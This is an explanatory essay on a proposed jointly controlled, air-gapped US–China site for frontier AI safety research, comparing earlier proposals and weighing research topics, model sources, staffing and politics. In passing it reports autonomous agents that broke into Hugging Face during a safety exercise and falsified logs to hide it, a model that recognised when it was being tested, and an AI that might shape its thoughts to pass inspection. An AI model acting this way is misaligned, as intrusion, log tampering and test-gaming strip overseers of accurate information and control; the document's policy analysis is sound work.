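# A jointly controlled, isolated research site for frontier AI safety

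## What is proposed and where the idea comes from

A jointly controlled, isolated research site for frontier AI safety is a proposed institution where scientists from rival states, in practice the United States and China, would study how to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems under control. Nobody has built such a site, which would be both an international laboratory and a high-security facility.

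A *joint-custody site* is a research site that rival states control together, so that none of them can operate, empty or take it alone. It could be a fenced compound in a third country, with a data centre full of AI chips, a dedicated power station, laboratories and staff housing. The computers would have no cable or radio link to the internet. American and Chinese researchers would work on the same AI models in the same rooms, and guards from both countries would watch the same gate. Both governments would have to consent before anyone could start a large experiment or carry a disk out of the building. Locks and equipment would enforce these rules, so a government that suddenly changed its mind could not simply remove the contents.

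The design combines ideas from several sources, and no known published proposal contains all of them. The neutral location and the lack of an internet connection come from proposals made in 2022 and 2023. The private power station and the locks that guard against the owners themselves draw more on precedents in other fields and on reasoning about what two partners who distrust each other would need.

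### What the site would hold

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *weights*. The developer sets these numbers through training, which means running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the weights until it performs well. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place.

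Training takes *compute*, meaning chips and the processing they do. Engineers often count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is the easiest part of AI to police. A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips can also be counted and kept behind locked doors, and only a handful of companies make them. Data, algorithms and finished models have none of these properties, because they are so easy to copy. A planner therefore has to provide physical security for the chips and, as a separate task, keep the weights of finished models from being copied.

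An *air gap* is the absence of any network link between a computer system and the outside world. It keeps remote thieves from reaching the model weights, and it keeps a misbehaving AI system from reaching anything beyond the compound. The need for the second protection seemed far-fetched until recently. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a 2026 case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents, built on models from the American company OpenAI, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

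*Safety work* is research meant to make AI systems understandable, testable and controllable, while *capability work* is research meant to make them able to do more. The two overlap, sometimes heavily, but the distinction matters because rivals have an obvious reason to share safety work and keep capability work to themselves. *Seizure* means that one party takes the site, its chips or its model weights without the others' consent.

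### From a fictional campus to a treaty body

Neutral ground for AI research is an idea at least as old as 2019: the references of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) include a work of that year entitled "A Neutral Hub for AI Research". An early version with a place on the map, though, is fiction. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a contest for plausible futures in which people had learned to control advanced AI before 2045. One entry, "A Safe Path", describes a global alliance that every advanced AI research institution must join and in which all the major powers take part. The alliance has a campus in Taiwan, close to the chip industry, and another on what the author calls the neutral territory of New Zealand. (The institute's podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Imagine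 A World*, names Mako Yass of Auckland as the contest's winner and gives his world the title "To Light", which seems to be the same entry under another name.)

The entry also proposes an experiment for its campuses. Researchers would learn to decode what an AI system believes, then ask it about the future, such as whether there would still be humans on an Earth-like world a century after it gained free access to the internet. They could present an alarming answer to world leaders as evidence from the system's own beliefs. In a later commentary, the author admitted a serious flaw in the plan, which is that a system that expected the inspection might arrange its own thoughts to pass it. The story is thin on institutional design, but it combines a safety experiment, neutral territory and rival powers, which most of the better-known later proposals do not.

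Ian Hogarth's "Island" is the best known of these. He described it as a thought experiment in "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay published in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Hogarth was then a technology investor, and soon afterwards he became chair of the British government's taskforce on AI models. In his thought experiment, specialists who want to build AI of superhuman ability would do so only inside one highly secure, air-gapped facility, and anyone else who tried would be breaking the law. Products would leave the island only after their makers had proved them safe. Narrower AI, such as a tool for reading medical scans, would be exempt from these rules, and regulators would treat it much as they treat new drugs.

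Hogarth was worried that a few companies were racing one another, and he wanted to take the profit motive out of the riskiest research. He cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as the precedent. He was much less concerned about China, because he thought American chip restrictions made it unlikely to race ahead. So he gave the Island an air gap and a monopoly, but didn't explain what would happen if two of its owners feared each other. CERN is a useful model for shared funding and public purpose, but much less so for secrecy, since it publishes its results and has no reason to hide its machines from its members.

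Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution for the Island. It would be a treaty body for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, and would have four characteristics.

- **Exclusive.** MAGIC would be the only facility in the world with permission to develop advanced AI.
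- **Safety-focused.** Its researchers would look for designs that are safe from the start, and would build more capable models only afterwards.
- **Secure.** It would be among the most heavily protected facilities on Earth.
- **Collective.** Many states would support it, and all of them would share the benefits.

The site's exclusivity depends on a ban on similar work elsewhere, which member states would impose by prohibiting training runs above a set size, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would refuse anything larger. Members would check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or cheated. A fixed limit would become less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same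 ability with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this and would lower the limit as needed, but the ban would then reach ever smaller data centres and become harder to police.

Researchers at the facility would start with models on the level of GPT-4, the leading system of 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would move on to slightly more capable models. If not, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Safety work can also turn into capability work. In the paper's example, researchers find a way to get the same performance from a smaller opaque model, which is easier to understand and contain. Anyone who applied that method to the largest models would get something far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

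The site's sensitive systems would be air-gapped and run on specialised encrypted hardware. The site would be remote from other activity and protected by patrols, cameras and biometric locks. Staff would work in separate compartments, so that few people saw the whole, and would accept background checks and continuing scrutiny of their private lives. They would sign secrecy agreements, with prison for breaking them, and promise not to take similar jobs after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues call for a neutral, secure location, and in a footnote they suggest a country like Singapore for its technical skill, stability and good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

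The paper cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as evidence that such secrecy can hold. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the public until 1945. But it is a poor example, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its designs to the Soviet Union, and a site staffed by scientists from rival states would face the same danger of spying.

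Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that one central laboratory may discover less than many competing ones would. They say researchers could do most of the work remotely, and a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might work as well, though less securely. Wide membership strengthens the ban but makes secrets harder to keep, so they would let many states join the ban and few people join the most sensitive research. They set aside the question of whether states would agree to any of this.

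### The features side by side

Later work proposes variations on the idea. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", an international project that would pool money for a large computing cluster. One version would train frontier models, another would apply AI to public goods such as medicine or clean energy, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would concentrate on understanding and controlling AI behaviour. Rival states could belong to it, as the United States, China and Russia all belong to the ITER fusion experiment in France. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that both sides of an agreement trust, perhaps newly built in a neutral country, where inspectors would re-run samples of each side's computing jobs to check its declarations. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security,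 argue for a joint US–China laboratory.

The table compares these proposals with the features of a joint-custody site. A blank cell means that no stated position supports an entry, not that the answer is "no".

| Proposal | Rival states as members | Neutral ground | Own power | Air gap | Protection against seizure | Safety work only | Ban on work outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Safe Path" (2022) | Yes, all major powers | Yes, one campus in New Zealand | | | | No | Yes, on reckless work |
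| Hogarth's Island (2023) | | | | Yes | | No | Yes |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for example Singapore | | Yes | | No | Yes |
| "CERN for AI Safety", Sastry and colleagues | Possible | | | | | Yes | |
| Trusted data centre, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Yes, as parties to an agreement | Possible | | | | No, verification | |
| Joint US–China laboratory, Lawfare | Yes | | | | | No | |

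The columns on power and seizure are empty. A policy paper can reasonably leave the power station to engineers, but the omission of seizure is harder to excuse, at least for MAGIC, which lists many security measures. These cover theft, leaks and disloyal staff, but not a member government that sends soldiers to the site or orders its own nationals to leave with the weights.

The isolated sites in the table are also not confined to safety work. Hogarth's Island and MAGIC have air gaps because they would build the dangerous AI systems. The "CERN for AI Safety" would not build such systems, and Sastry and colleagues specify no air gap for it. A joint-custody site would combine the secure, isolated site from one family of proposals with the modest research programme from the other.

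### Three purposes that pull apart

People who propose a shared site have different aims for it, and it is easy to switch from one aim to another without noticing that the design has to change too.

A site for *shared safety work* would produce knowledge that both sides can use, such as a test for whether a model is deceiving its examiners. Each side would keep what it had learned if the partnership ended. The "CERN for AI Safety" has this aim, as does the AI Safety Project that Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification. The site would need models close enough to the frontier for its findings to apply there, but it need not be the only site in the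 world or the best equipped.

Hogarth and the MAGIC paper both propose a different kind of site, one with a *monopoly on dangerous development*. All frontier development would happen there, which only works if the ban on it elsewhere holds, because one hidden training run outside would defeat the purpose. The better the ban works, the more valuable the site is to seize, since whoever takes it would hold the only frontier models in existence. A monopoly site therefore needs more protection against seizure than any other kind.

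Goldstein and Salib want a site that *keeps rivals level*. They reason that if both powers obtain transformative AI at the same time, the existing balance between them will survive and neither will have reason to strike first. Such a site must do capability work, and do it better than any domestic laboratory, or its members will put their best people elsewhere. Its results must also leave the site and reach both governments at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with strict isolation. Sastry and colleagues suggest that states could get there in stages, with each raising its contribution as the other does. The more a state has put into the joint project, they argue, the less likely it is to have a secret one of equal size. This is plausible for money and chips but less so for ideas, which a state can contribute and still keep.

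The joint-custody site is a form of shared safety work, so it does not depend on a worldwide ban or promise to equalise anyone's power. Whether it needs an air gap and a double lock depends on the models being studied. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model, so isolating research on those protects very little. Unreleased frontier weights do need protection, because each side would be bringing in the files it most wants to keep from the other.

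### What governments have proposed

No government was publicly known to have proposed such a site by early October 2026. The nearest official step is an agreement between the US and China in late September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) presents as part of a contest over who writes the rules. The article does not mention a shared compound or data centre as part of the proposal.

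Private suggestions have been similar. The writer of the newsletter *Sinocism*, who signs as Bill, drafted *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* with the help of an AI model. It proposes that senior officials meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and allows for joint research "where appropriate".

Official opinion in Washington currently allows little further cooperation with China on AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, argued in September that the United States could neither trust China on AI nor check its promises, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

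## Choosing the research and the researchers

Planners have to decide what the site may study before almost anything else, because the research determines which models, computers and people the site needs. "Safety work" is too loose a definition, because it overlaps with capability work. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This training makes models better behaved and also more useful. American and Chinese officials could each fairly worry about the other country's researchers taking the next such method home.

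### Which topics rivals can share

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and twenty co-authors try to clarify these worries in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They name four risks of joint research.

- It could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, which a state would dislike if it had hoped to get there alone.
- It could help one partner more than the other, so that a leading state loses some of its lead.
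- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To study how an AI system might attack a country's digital networks, for example, researchers need to know a good deal about those networks.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, such as the chance to hide a backdoor, or secret way in, in software that both sides use.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these tests to four areas of research. *Verification* covers technical ways of checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. *Protocols* are written procedures and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident. *Infrastructure* is the computers and software researchers use. *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The table shows their rating of each risk.

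| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

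They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on the latter two. The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and leave out the benefits of each area. The ratings also apply to cooperation in general. In a shared compound, foreigners would spend months near one another's equipment, so a planner should probably treat the ratings as a lower bound on the risk.

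The pattern in the table is a problem for anyone who wants to build a site. Protocols carry the least risk, but a committee can write them without a dedicated site. Infrastructure carries the most, and a joint-custody site is shared infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a similar idea, an international research cluster where several states would jointly run the computers for safety research. The site would therefore carry some risk before anyone had chosen a topic. Building it from scratch would reduce that risk, since much of the worry about secrets concerns shared systems that build on existing national ones.

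A Cold War case suggests what makes a good research topic. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were so simple that Americans could explain them without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Researchers at the site would likewise want topics where they can explain a safety device without explaining the AI system it protects.

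### Three projects put to the test

A shared method for *verifying compute use* comes closest to that ideal, because knowing how to count calculations does not help anyone build a better model. If two governments agreed to limit the size of their training runs, each would need to check how much work the other's chips were doing, preferably without seeing the models. A counter built into the chip, or a device attached to it, might report the total. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of checking with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that observers see little more than the treaty allows.

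The risks in this project come from the hardware. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to put a tamper-proof counter in it, and inspectors could learn details of a data centre's security systems. A partner could also help design the counter, hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to report false totals. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. Some proposed devices would work without detailed knowledge of the chip.

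A joint site could add a more demanding trial, in which engineers from each country spend months trying to cheat the counter on chips that both countries own, with no frontier model in the building. Demand for the results is wide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, lists hardware of this kind among the needs that recur across the field. Such hardware would let companies or states prove that they were keeping a promise without revealing trade secrets.

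A *shared test for dangerous capabilities* is harder to contain. It might measure how much a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. To find the worst case, testers try to get the best possible performance from the model, a process called elicitation. One early technique was to tell a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A rival who learns new elicitation methods from joint testing can therefore use them to improve its own models. The test also gives anyone who wants to build a dangerous system a score to aim for, and a good set of questions about weapons could reveal which steps a country's own experts find difficult.

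The partners could divide the work to avoid most of this. Both teams would write the testing software and agree on how to score the answers, while each government would keep its weapons questions secret and run them privately. Governments already share software of this kind. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, used two members' tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a pilot exercise.

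Isolation may create a scientific problem, because some recent models recognise when people are testing them and change their behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Claude 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being tested so often that the tests could not give reliable evidence of its real intentions. A model in an air-gapped compound would have even more clues, because it could not reach any real website, so researchers would have to build a convincing imitation of the internet. But both countries also face this problem at home, and a better way to disguise tests would help both without revealing anything about weapons.

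*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate it, but by their tests, if Chinese researchers did this work on an American company's frontier model, the risk of helping a rival would fairly clearly exceed anything in the table. The researchers would need to handle the model's weights and its architecture, which is the plan of how its parts fit together. Close study might also show how to make a model cheaper to run, or how to strip out its safeguards.

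Interpretability methods are much less sensitive than the models they are applied to, so the danger of the work depends mostly on which model researchers study. They could develop a technique for detecting deception on a model that anyone can download, and then publish the technique. Obtaining a suitable model was already the main difficulty in an earlier plan for an international safety laboratory.

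### The AI Safety Project and its missing models

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, called that laboratory the AI Safety Project and modelled it on CERN and the ITER fusion experiment. The Project would have large computers, its own engineers and agreements to use leading developers' AI models. It would recruit the world's best researchers to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. They argue that safety research may be underfunded by default because it is a public good. A prestigious centre with exceptional equipment could also attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else.

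The Project can't do much without the models, and their owners have good reasons not to share them. According to Ho and colleagues, a visiting researcher could take a model by copying its weights, training an imitation on its answers, or learning enough about its architecture and training to build another.

Some research needs less access. Testers can do a lot through an API, which lets them send a model questions and receive answers without access to the weights. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but Ho and colleagues think older models may be enough for them. The paper also suggests keeping information in separate compartments, reviewing research internally and restricting who may join.

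Restricting membership would work for a club of allies, which is roughly how the Project would start. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to lead it with AI companies and civil society groups, and hoped for broad membership later. A joint-custody site would include the rival from the first day, so it would have to rely on the other protections.

Owners have become more reluctant since 2023. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown security flaws in software, and shared the model with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. In June the American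 government used its export-control powers to restrict foreign access. By mid-July only approved American users could have access to Mythos 5, the more capable of the two models the order covered. So even a willing company would have needed Washington's permission to place that model in a shared compound.

MacCarthy and Schonander support talks with China on AI risk but would keep access to American models off the agenda. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national database of software flaws reported an alleged backdoor in it. Chinese engineers might not want an American model on shared machines even if someone offered it.

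### Four sources of models

The site could use models that are already public, accept deposits from companies, train its own, or build small ones for particular experiments.

**Open-weight models** are the easiest choice. Casper and Mindermann report that the best of them trail the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. Chinese companies release most of the models they make, so they could hardly object to American researchers studying them. The work also has practical value, because nobody yet knows how to put lasting safeguards on a model that its users can retrain. An air gap matters only if researchers deliberately retrain a model to do harm, which is how testers find out what a criminal could do with it. The retrained copy would be more dangerous than the original and should stay inside the site. The main scientific drawback is the models' age, since new kinds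 of misbehaviour may appear first in the newest models.

**Deposited company models** would solve the age problem, and running an existing model takes far less compute than training one, but they would also put secrets at the greatest risk. A site could keep the weights in locked machines and give most researchers only an API, but interpretability researchers would still need access to the models' internals. Companies would be more willing to deposit older models, especially any that rivals had since publicly matched, but an open model of similar ability might then do just as well. Companies are therefore least likely to deposit the models that would add most to the research.

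**A model trained on site** would belong to both partners from the start. Scientists could watch it develop and pause training at any point to examine it, which outside researchers can seldom do with a frontier model. But building one is capability work. It requires an enormous data centre, and each side's engineers would have to bring the training methods their employers guard most closely. They would go home knowing the other side's methods, and the finished weights would give each government a reason to seize the site. This option makes more sense for a monopoly site.

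**Small purpose-built models** avoid nearly all of these problems. Researchers could train a small model to have a known fault, such as lying about one subject, and then ask a second team to find the fault without knowing what it is. The first team can then tell whether the second team found it. With frontier models, usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. However, a tool that catches a small model lying may fail on a much larger one.

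| Source | Scientific value | Secrets at risk | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | High, but some months behind the frontier | Almost none, unless researchers retrain the model to do harm | Moderate |
| Deposited company models | Highest, if they are recent | Very high | Moderate |
| Model trained on site | High, with a view of the whole training process | High, including both sides' training methods | Very large |
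| Small purpose-built models | Good for testing methods, uncertain for large models | Very low | Small |

The most workable plan would begin with small models and open weights. When a method worked on those, each government or company could test it on its own secret models without sending them to the site. Neither side could be sure that the other was reporting its private results honestly, but both would have a better method than before. The site could accept deposits of secret models later, if both sides trusted its security and working practices enough.

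This plan also weakens the case for the full compound, because most research on public models can be done at an ordinary university. The remaining research is what justifies the site's cost. It includes attacks on verification hardware, experiments with deliberately dangerous versions of open models, and perhaps one day work on a deposited frontier model.

### Who would work there

Researchers could work in mixed teams of Americans and Chinese, or in parallel teams that run the same experiment separately and compare results. Parallel teams reveal less to each other, and if they reach the same answer, both governments have reason to believe it. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a similar arrangement for diplomacy. In "parallel" discussions, a term they take from the China scholar Matt Sheehan, each country shares what it has learned without making its own safety measures depend on the other's.

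Mixed teams are better where the main fear is sabotage. An American engineer will trust a compute counter more after watching a Chinese colleague build it, and vice versa. So a planner might choose mixed teams for verification and parallel teams for work on dangerous capabilities. Either way, the two groups need matching skills. At the US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the conversation's drift to politics and trade.

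People also learn from working together, whatever the rules on sharing documents. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory the American company opened in China in 1998, introduced deep residual networks. Bucknall and colleagues say this design greatly advanced deep learning, the approach behind modern AI. The laboratory's first head went on to found a leading Chinese AI company. Supporters of joint research can correctly say that the laboratory's discovery helped everyone, and sceptics in Washington can correctly say that an American company trained its competitors. A narrow research programme would reduce how much researchers at a joint site learn from each other, but they would still learn something.

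Ho and colleagues warn that an international project could pull safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they may learn more and do more good. They propose dual appointments, so that scientists can work for both. This suits an open laboratory much better than a guarded one, because someone who moved between OpenAI and the site every week would carry secrets in both directions, even without taking any documents or devices.

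Fixed stays would be easier to manage. Six to twelve months seems reasonable, since a shorter visit leaves little time to learn a complicated experiment, and a longer one would begin to damage a career in a field where public models may catch up with the frontier within a year. The site could reduce this harm by isolating only its computers. Researchers could then read the news and new papers in the staff housing, provided that nothing electronic passes between the housing and the laboratory.

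Limits on later employment raise a similar trade-off. The MAGIC proposal would forbid staff from taking similar jobs after they left, but a young scientist who accepted that would give up most of a career. Courts in one country would also struggle to enforce the ban against someone who had gone home to the other. A waiting period makes more sense. It could last until the secrets a person had seen were out of date, which might take less than a year for some model designs. Knowledge of the site's locks and guards stays useful much longer, so technicians who maintain the locks would need stricter terms.

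University scientists might volunteer to work at the site, because few of them have large computers of their own. Company researchers already have such computers and would gain less. For both groups, the main deterrent may be political. Xiao, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants them to be able to talk without fearing that it will make later travel or academic exchange harder. Half a year in a compound with the other country's scientists would raise that fear much more than a two-day meeting would. Both governments would need to promise in writing that working at the site would not count against anyone's visa, security clearance or job.

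An intelligence service would want an officer on the staff, and each government will suspect the other's nominees. Yaqi Li observes in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay published by China Focus, that Western researchers already have doubts of this kind about some Chinese co-authors, whose institutions may have direct government ties. Letting each side reject the other's candidates would help, but if both used this right freely, the site would have very few staff. Searches of staff would have to deal with the remaining risk.

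Isolation would almost certainly slow the work. AI researchers download other people's code all the time, and at the site someone would have to inspect each package first and review results before they left. Isolation would also hurt verification research, which benefits from having as many outsiders as possible look for flaws. The site should therefore publish its verification designs, even if it publishes little else.

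Large joint projects can be slow even without an air gap. The ITER fusion project is nine years behind schedule, as Bucknall and colleagues note, and private companies may overtake it. A delay that long would defeat the purpose of an AI laboratory, because its equipment and research questions could both be obsolete before it opened. This is another reason to start with small models and bought-in chips rather than an ambitious training programme.

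### What American and Chinese researchers already produce together

The site would have existing collaboration to build on. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. However, most American research on AI safety still has no foreign co-author.

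The best-known recent shared research agenda is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). It sets out the problems that more than 100 people from 11 countries considered most important when they met in Singapore in April 2025. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All took part as individuals and did not speak for their employers.

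A second meeting in May 2026 produced the updated edition. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and institutes, but the 2026 list also includes people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. This matters for a site that would use company models, because the firms that own them were now taking part on both sides.

Both editions argue that competitors can safely share some research, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. They suggest certain verification methods, standards for managing risk, and risk evaluations. This support for the ratings in the table above is not fully independent, because both editions cite Bucknall's work for the idea and Sören Mindermann helped to write all three documents. Tegmark and colleagues also call for secure facilities where outsiders could test models thoroughly without being able to steal them. A joint-custody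 site would have to meet the same technical need, though they don't propose a shared compound.

Smaller groups have met for longer. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, began an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security in October 2019. It had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side publishes its own research reports, and the dialogue has also produced three reports on terminology. A joint glossary, last updated in January 2026, lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two sides are working in parallel, and it makes sense for them to agree on terms before they share a laboratory.

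The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from both countries. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. In March 2026, researchers from the American organisation that convenes these dialogues met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI.

Li argues in China Focus that research cooperation of this sort grew while official relations worsened because it needs neither government money nor a diplomatic agreement. Xiao is more pessimistic about direct contact. Both could be right if well-known scientists are still being invited while ordinary researchers find it harder to travel. Xiao wrote later than Li and helps run one of the dialogues, but she is also urging Washington to change its policy, which gives her a reason to stress the damage.

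Nearly all of this output consists of agendas, definitions and joint statements. Scientists could write these without sharing a computer or trusting one another with a model, so the output is only modest evidence that they could run a laboratory together. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to discuss testing methods, incident reporting and responsible release. Such a group could also run a single experiment on an openly released model in a third country. If the two teams could not manage that, there would be little point in building them a shared site.

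## Getting rival states to agree

Even a single joint experiment in a third country needs the consent of two governments. Their officials would have to issue visas, license the chips, pay the bills and take the blame if a secret leaked. A full site would require much more of them, and how much more depends on its purpose.

### What each government would gain and lose

The best reason for the United States to join is that its safety depends partly on Chinese laboratories. If an AI agent from a Chinese company escaped its owner's control and shut down a hospital in Ohio, American regulators would have no authority over its developers. A joint site would give American officials some influence over how Chinese developers test their models. It could also produce verification equipment that operators in both countries would trust enough to install.

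The main reason for the United States to refuse is its lead in AI. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. If the two countries shared equally, the United States would give away more than it got. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in the AI talks with China. On 20 November 2026, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Anyone who considers the lead a safety measure will see a joint laboratory as a way of giving it up.

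China would gain contact with American methods, equal standing with the leading AI power and possibly access to better chips. The chips matter a good deal. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. But Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the best chips that the American company Nvidia may sell them under licence, because China wants to build its own. So second-rate hardware would probably not persuade Beijing to join. The newest chips might, but those are the ones Washington least wants Chinese engineers to use.

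Chinese officials may also suspect that safety proposals are meant to hold China back. In early December, senior Chinese AI advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, a member of the national AI advisory committee, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. Yet the advisers welcomed cooperation with the United States on safety risks, and Gong suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil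 aviation. The advisers do not speak for the government, but their position leaves room for a safety laboratory and very little for limits on Chinese development.

### The case for building the best laboratory together

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a much bolder plan, based on the danger of the AI race itself.

1. A race for military supremacy through AI is dangerous for both countries, even before anyone wins. A country that falls behind may attack while it still has a chance.
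2. Disarmament will not solve this. A state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but a state that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth.
3. A model is a file, so the leader can give its rival a copy at practically no cost. If the leader always did this, neither side could gain a decisive advantage.
4. Neither side would believe a promise to share, because the other could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one.
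5. The two countries should therefore build the best AI laboratory in the world together. As long as it stays the best, each country knows that it is at the frontier when it uses the laboratory's models.

The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under a name like "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay in the field, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it until it had more compute than anyone else. Technical gossip between staff, which companies usually try to stop, would help keep either country from getting ahead. Engineers would train one base model and then adapt it into American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics and values.

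The partners would also split the *inference compute*, the chips that run a finished model, roughly in half. A model is easy to copy, but each running copy needs chips, so a country with the same model as its rival but one ten-thousandth of the compute could run only one copy for every 10,000 of its rival's.

The weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. A joint laboratory does not stop either government from running a secret one, where it can build a better model than the joint laboratory has. Goldstein and Salib replace each government's promise to share its best model with a promise that it has no better model than the joint one, and they offer no way to check this.

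Some arithmetic shows how much checking the plan would need. Suppose the larger partner owns *a* chips and the smaller partner owns *b*, and each gives the laboratory the same share *s* of what it has. The laboratory then has *s*(*a* + *b*) chips, and the larger partner has (1 − *s*)*a* left at home. The laboratory has more than the larger partner only if

*s* > *a* / (2*a* + *b*).

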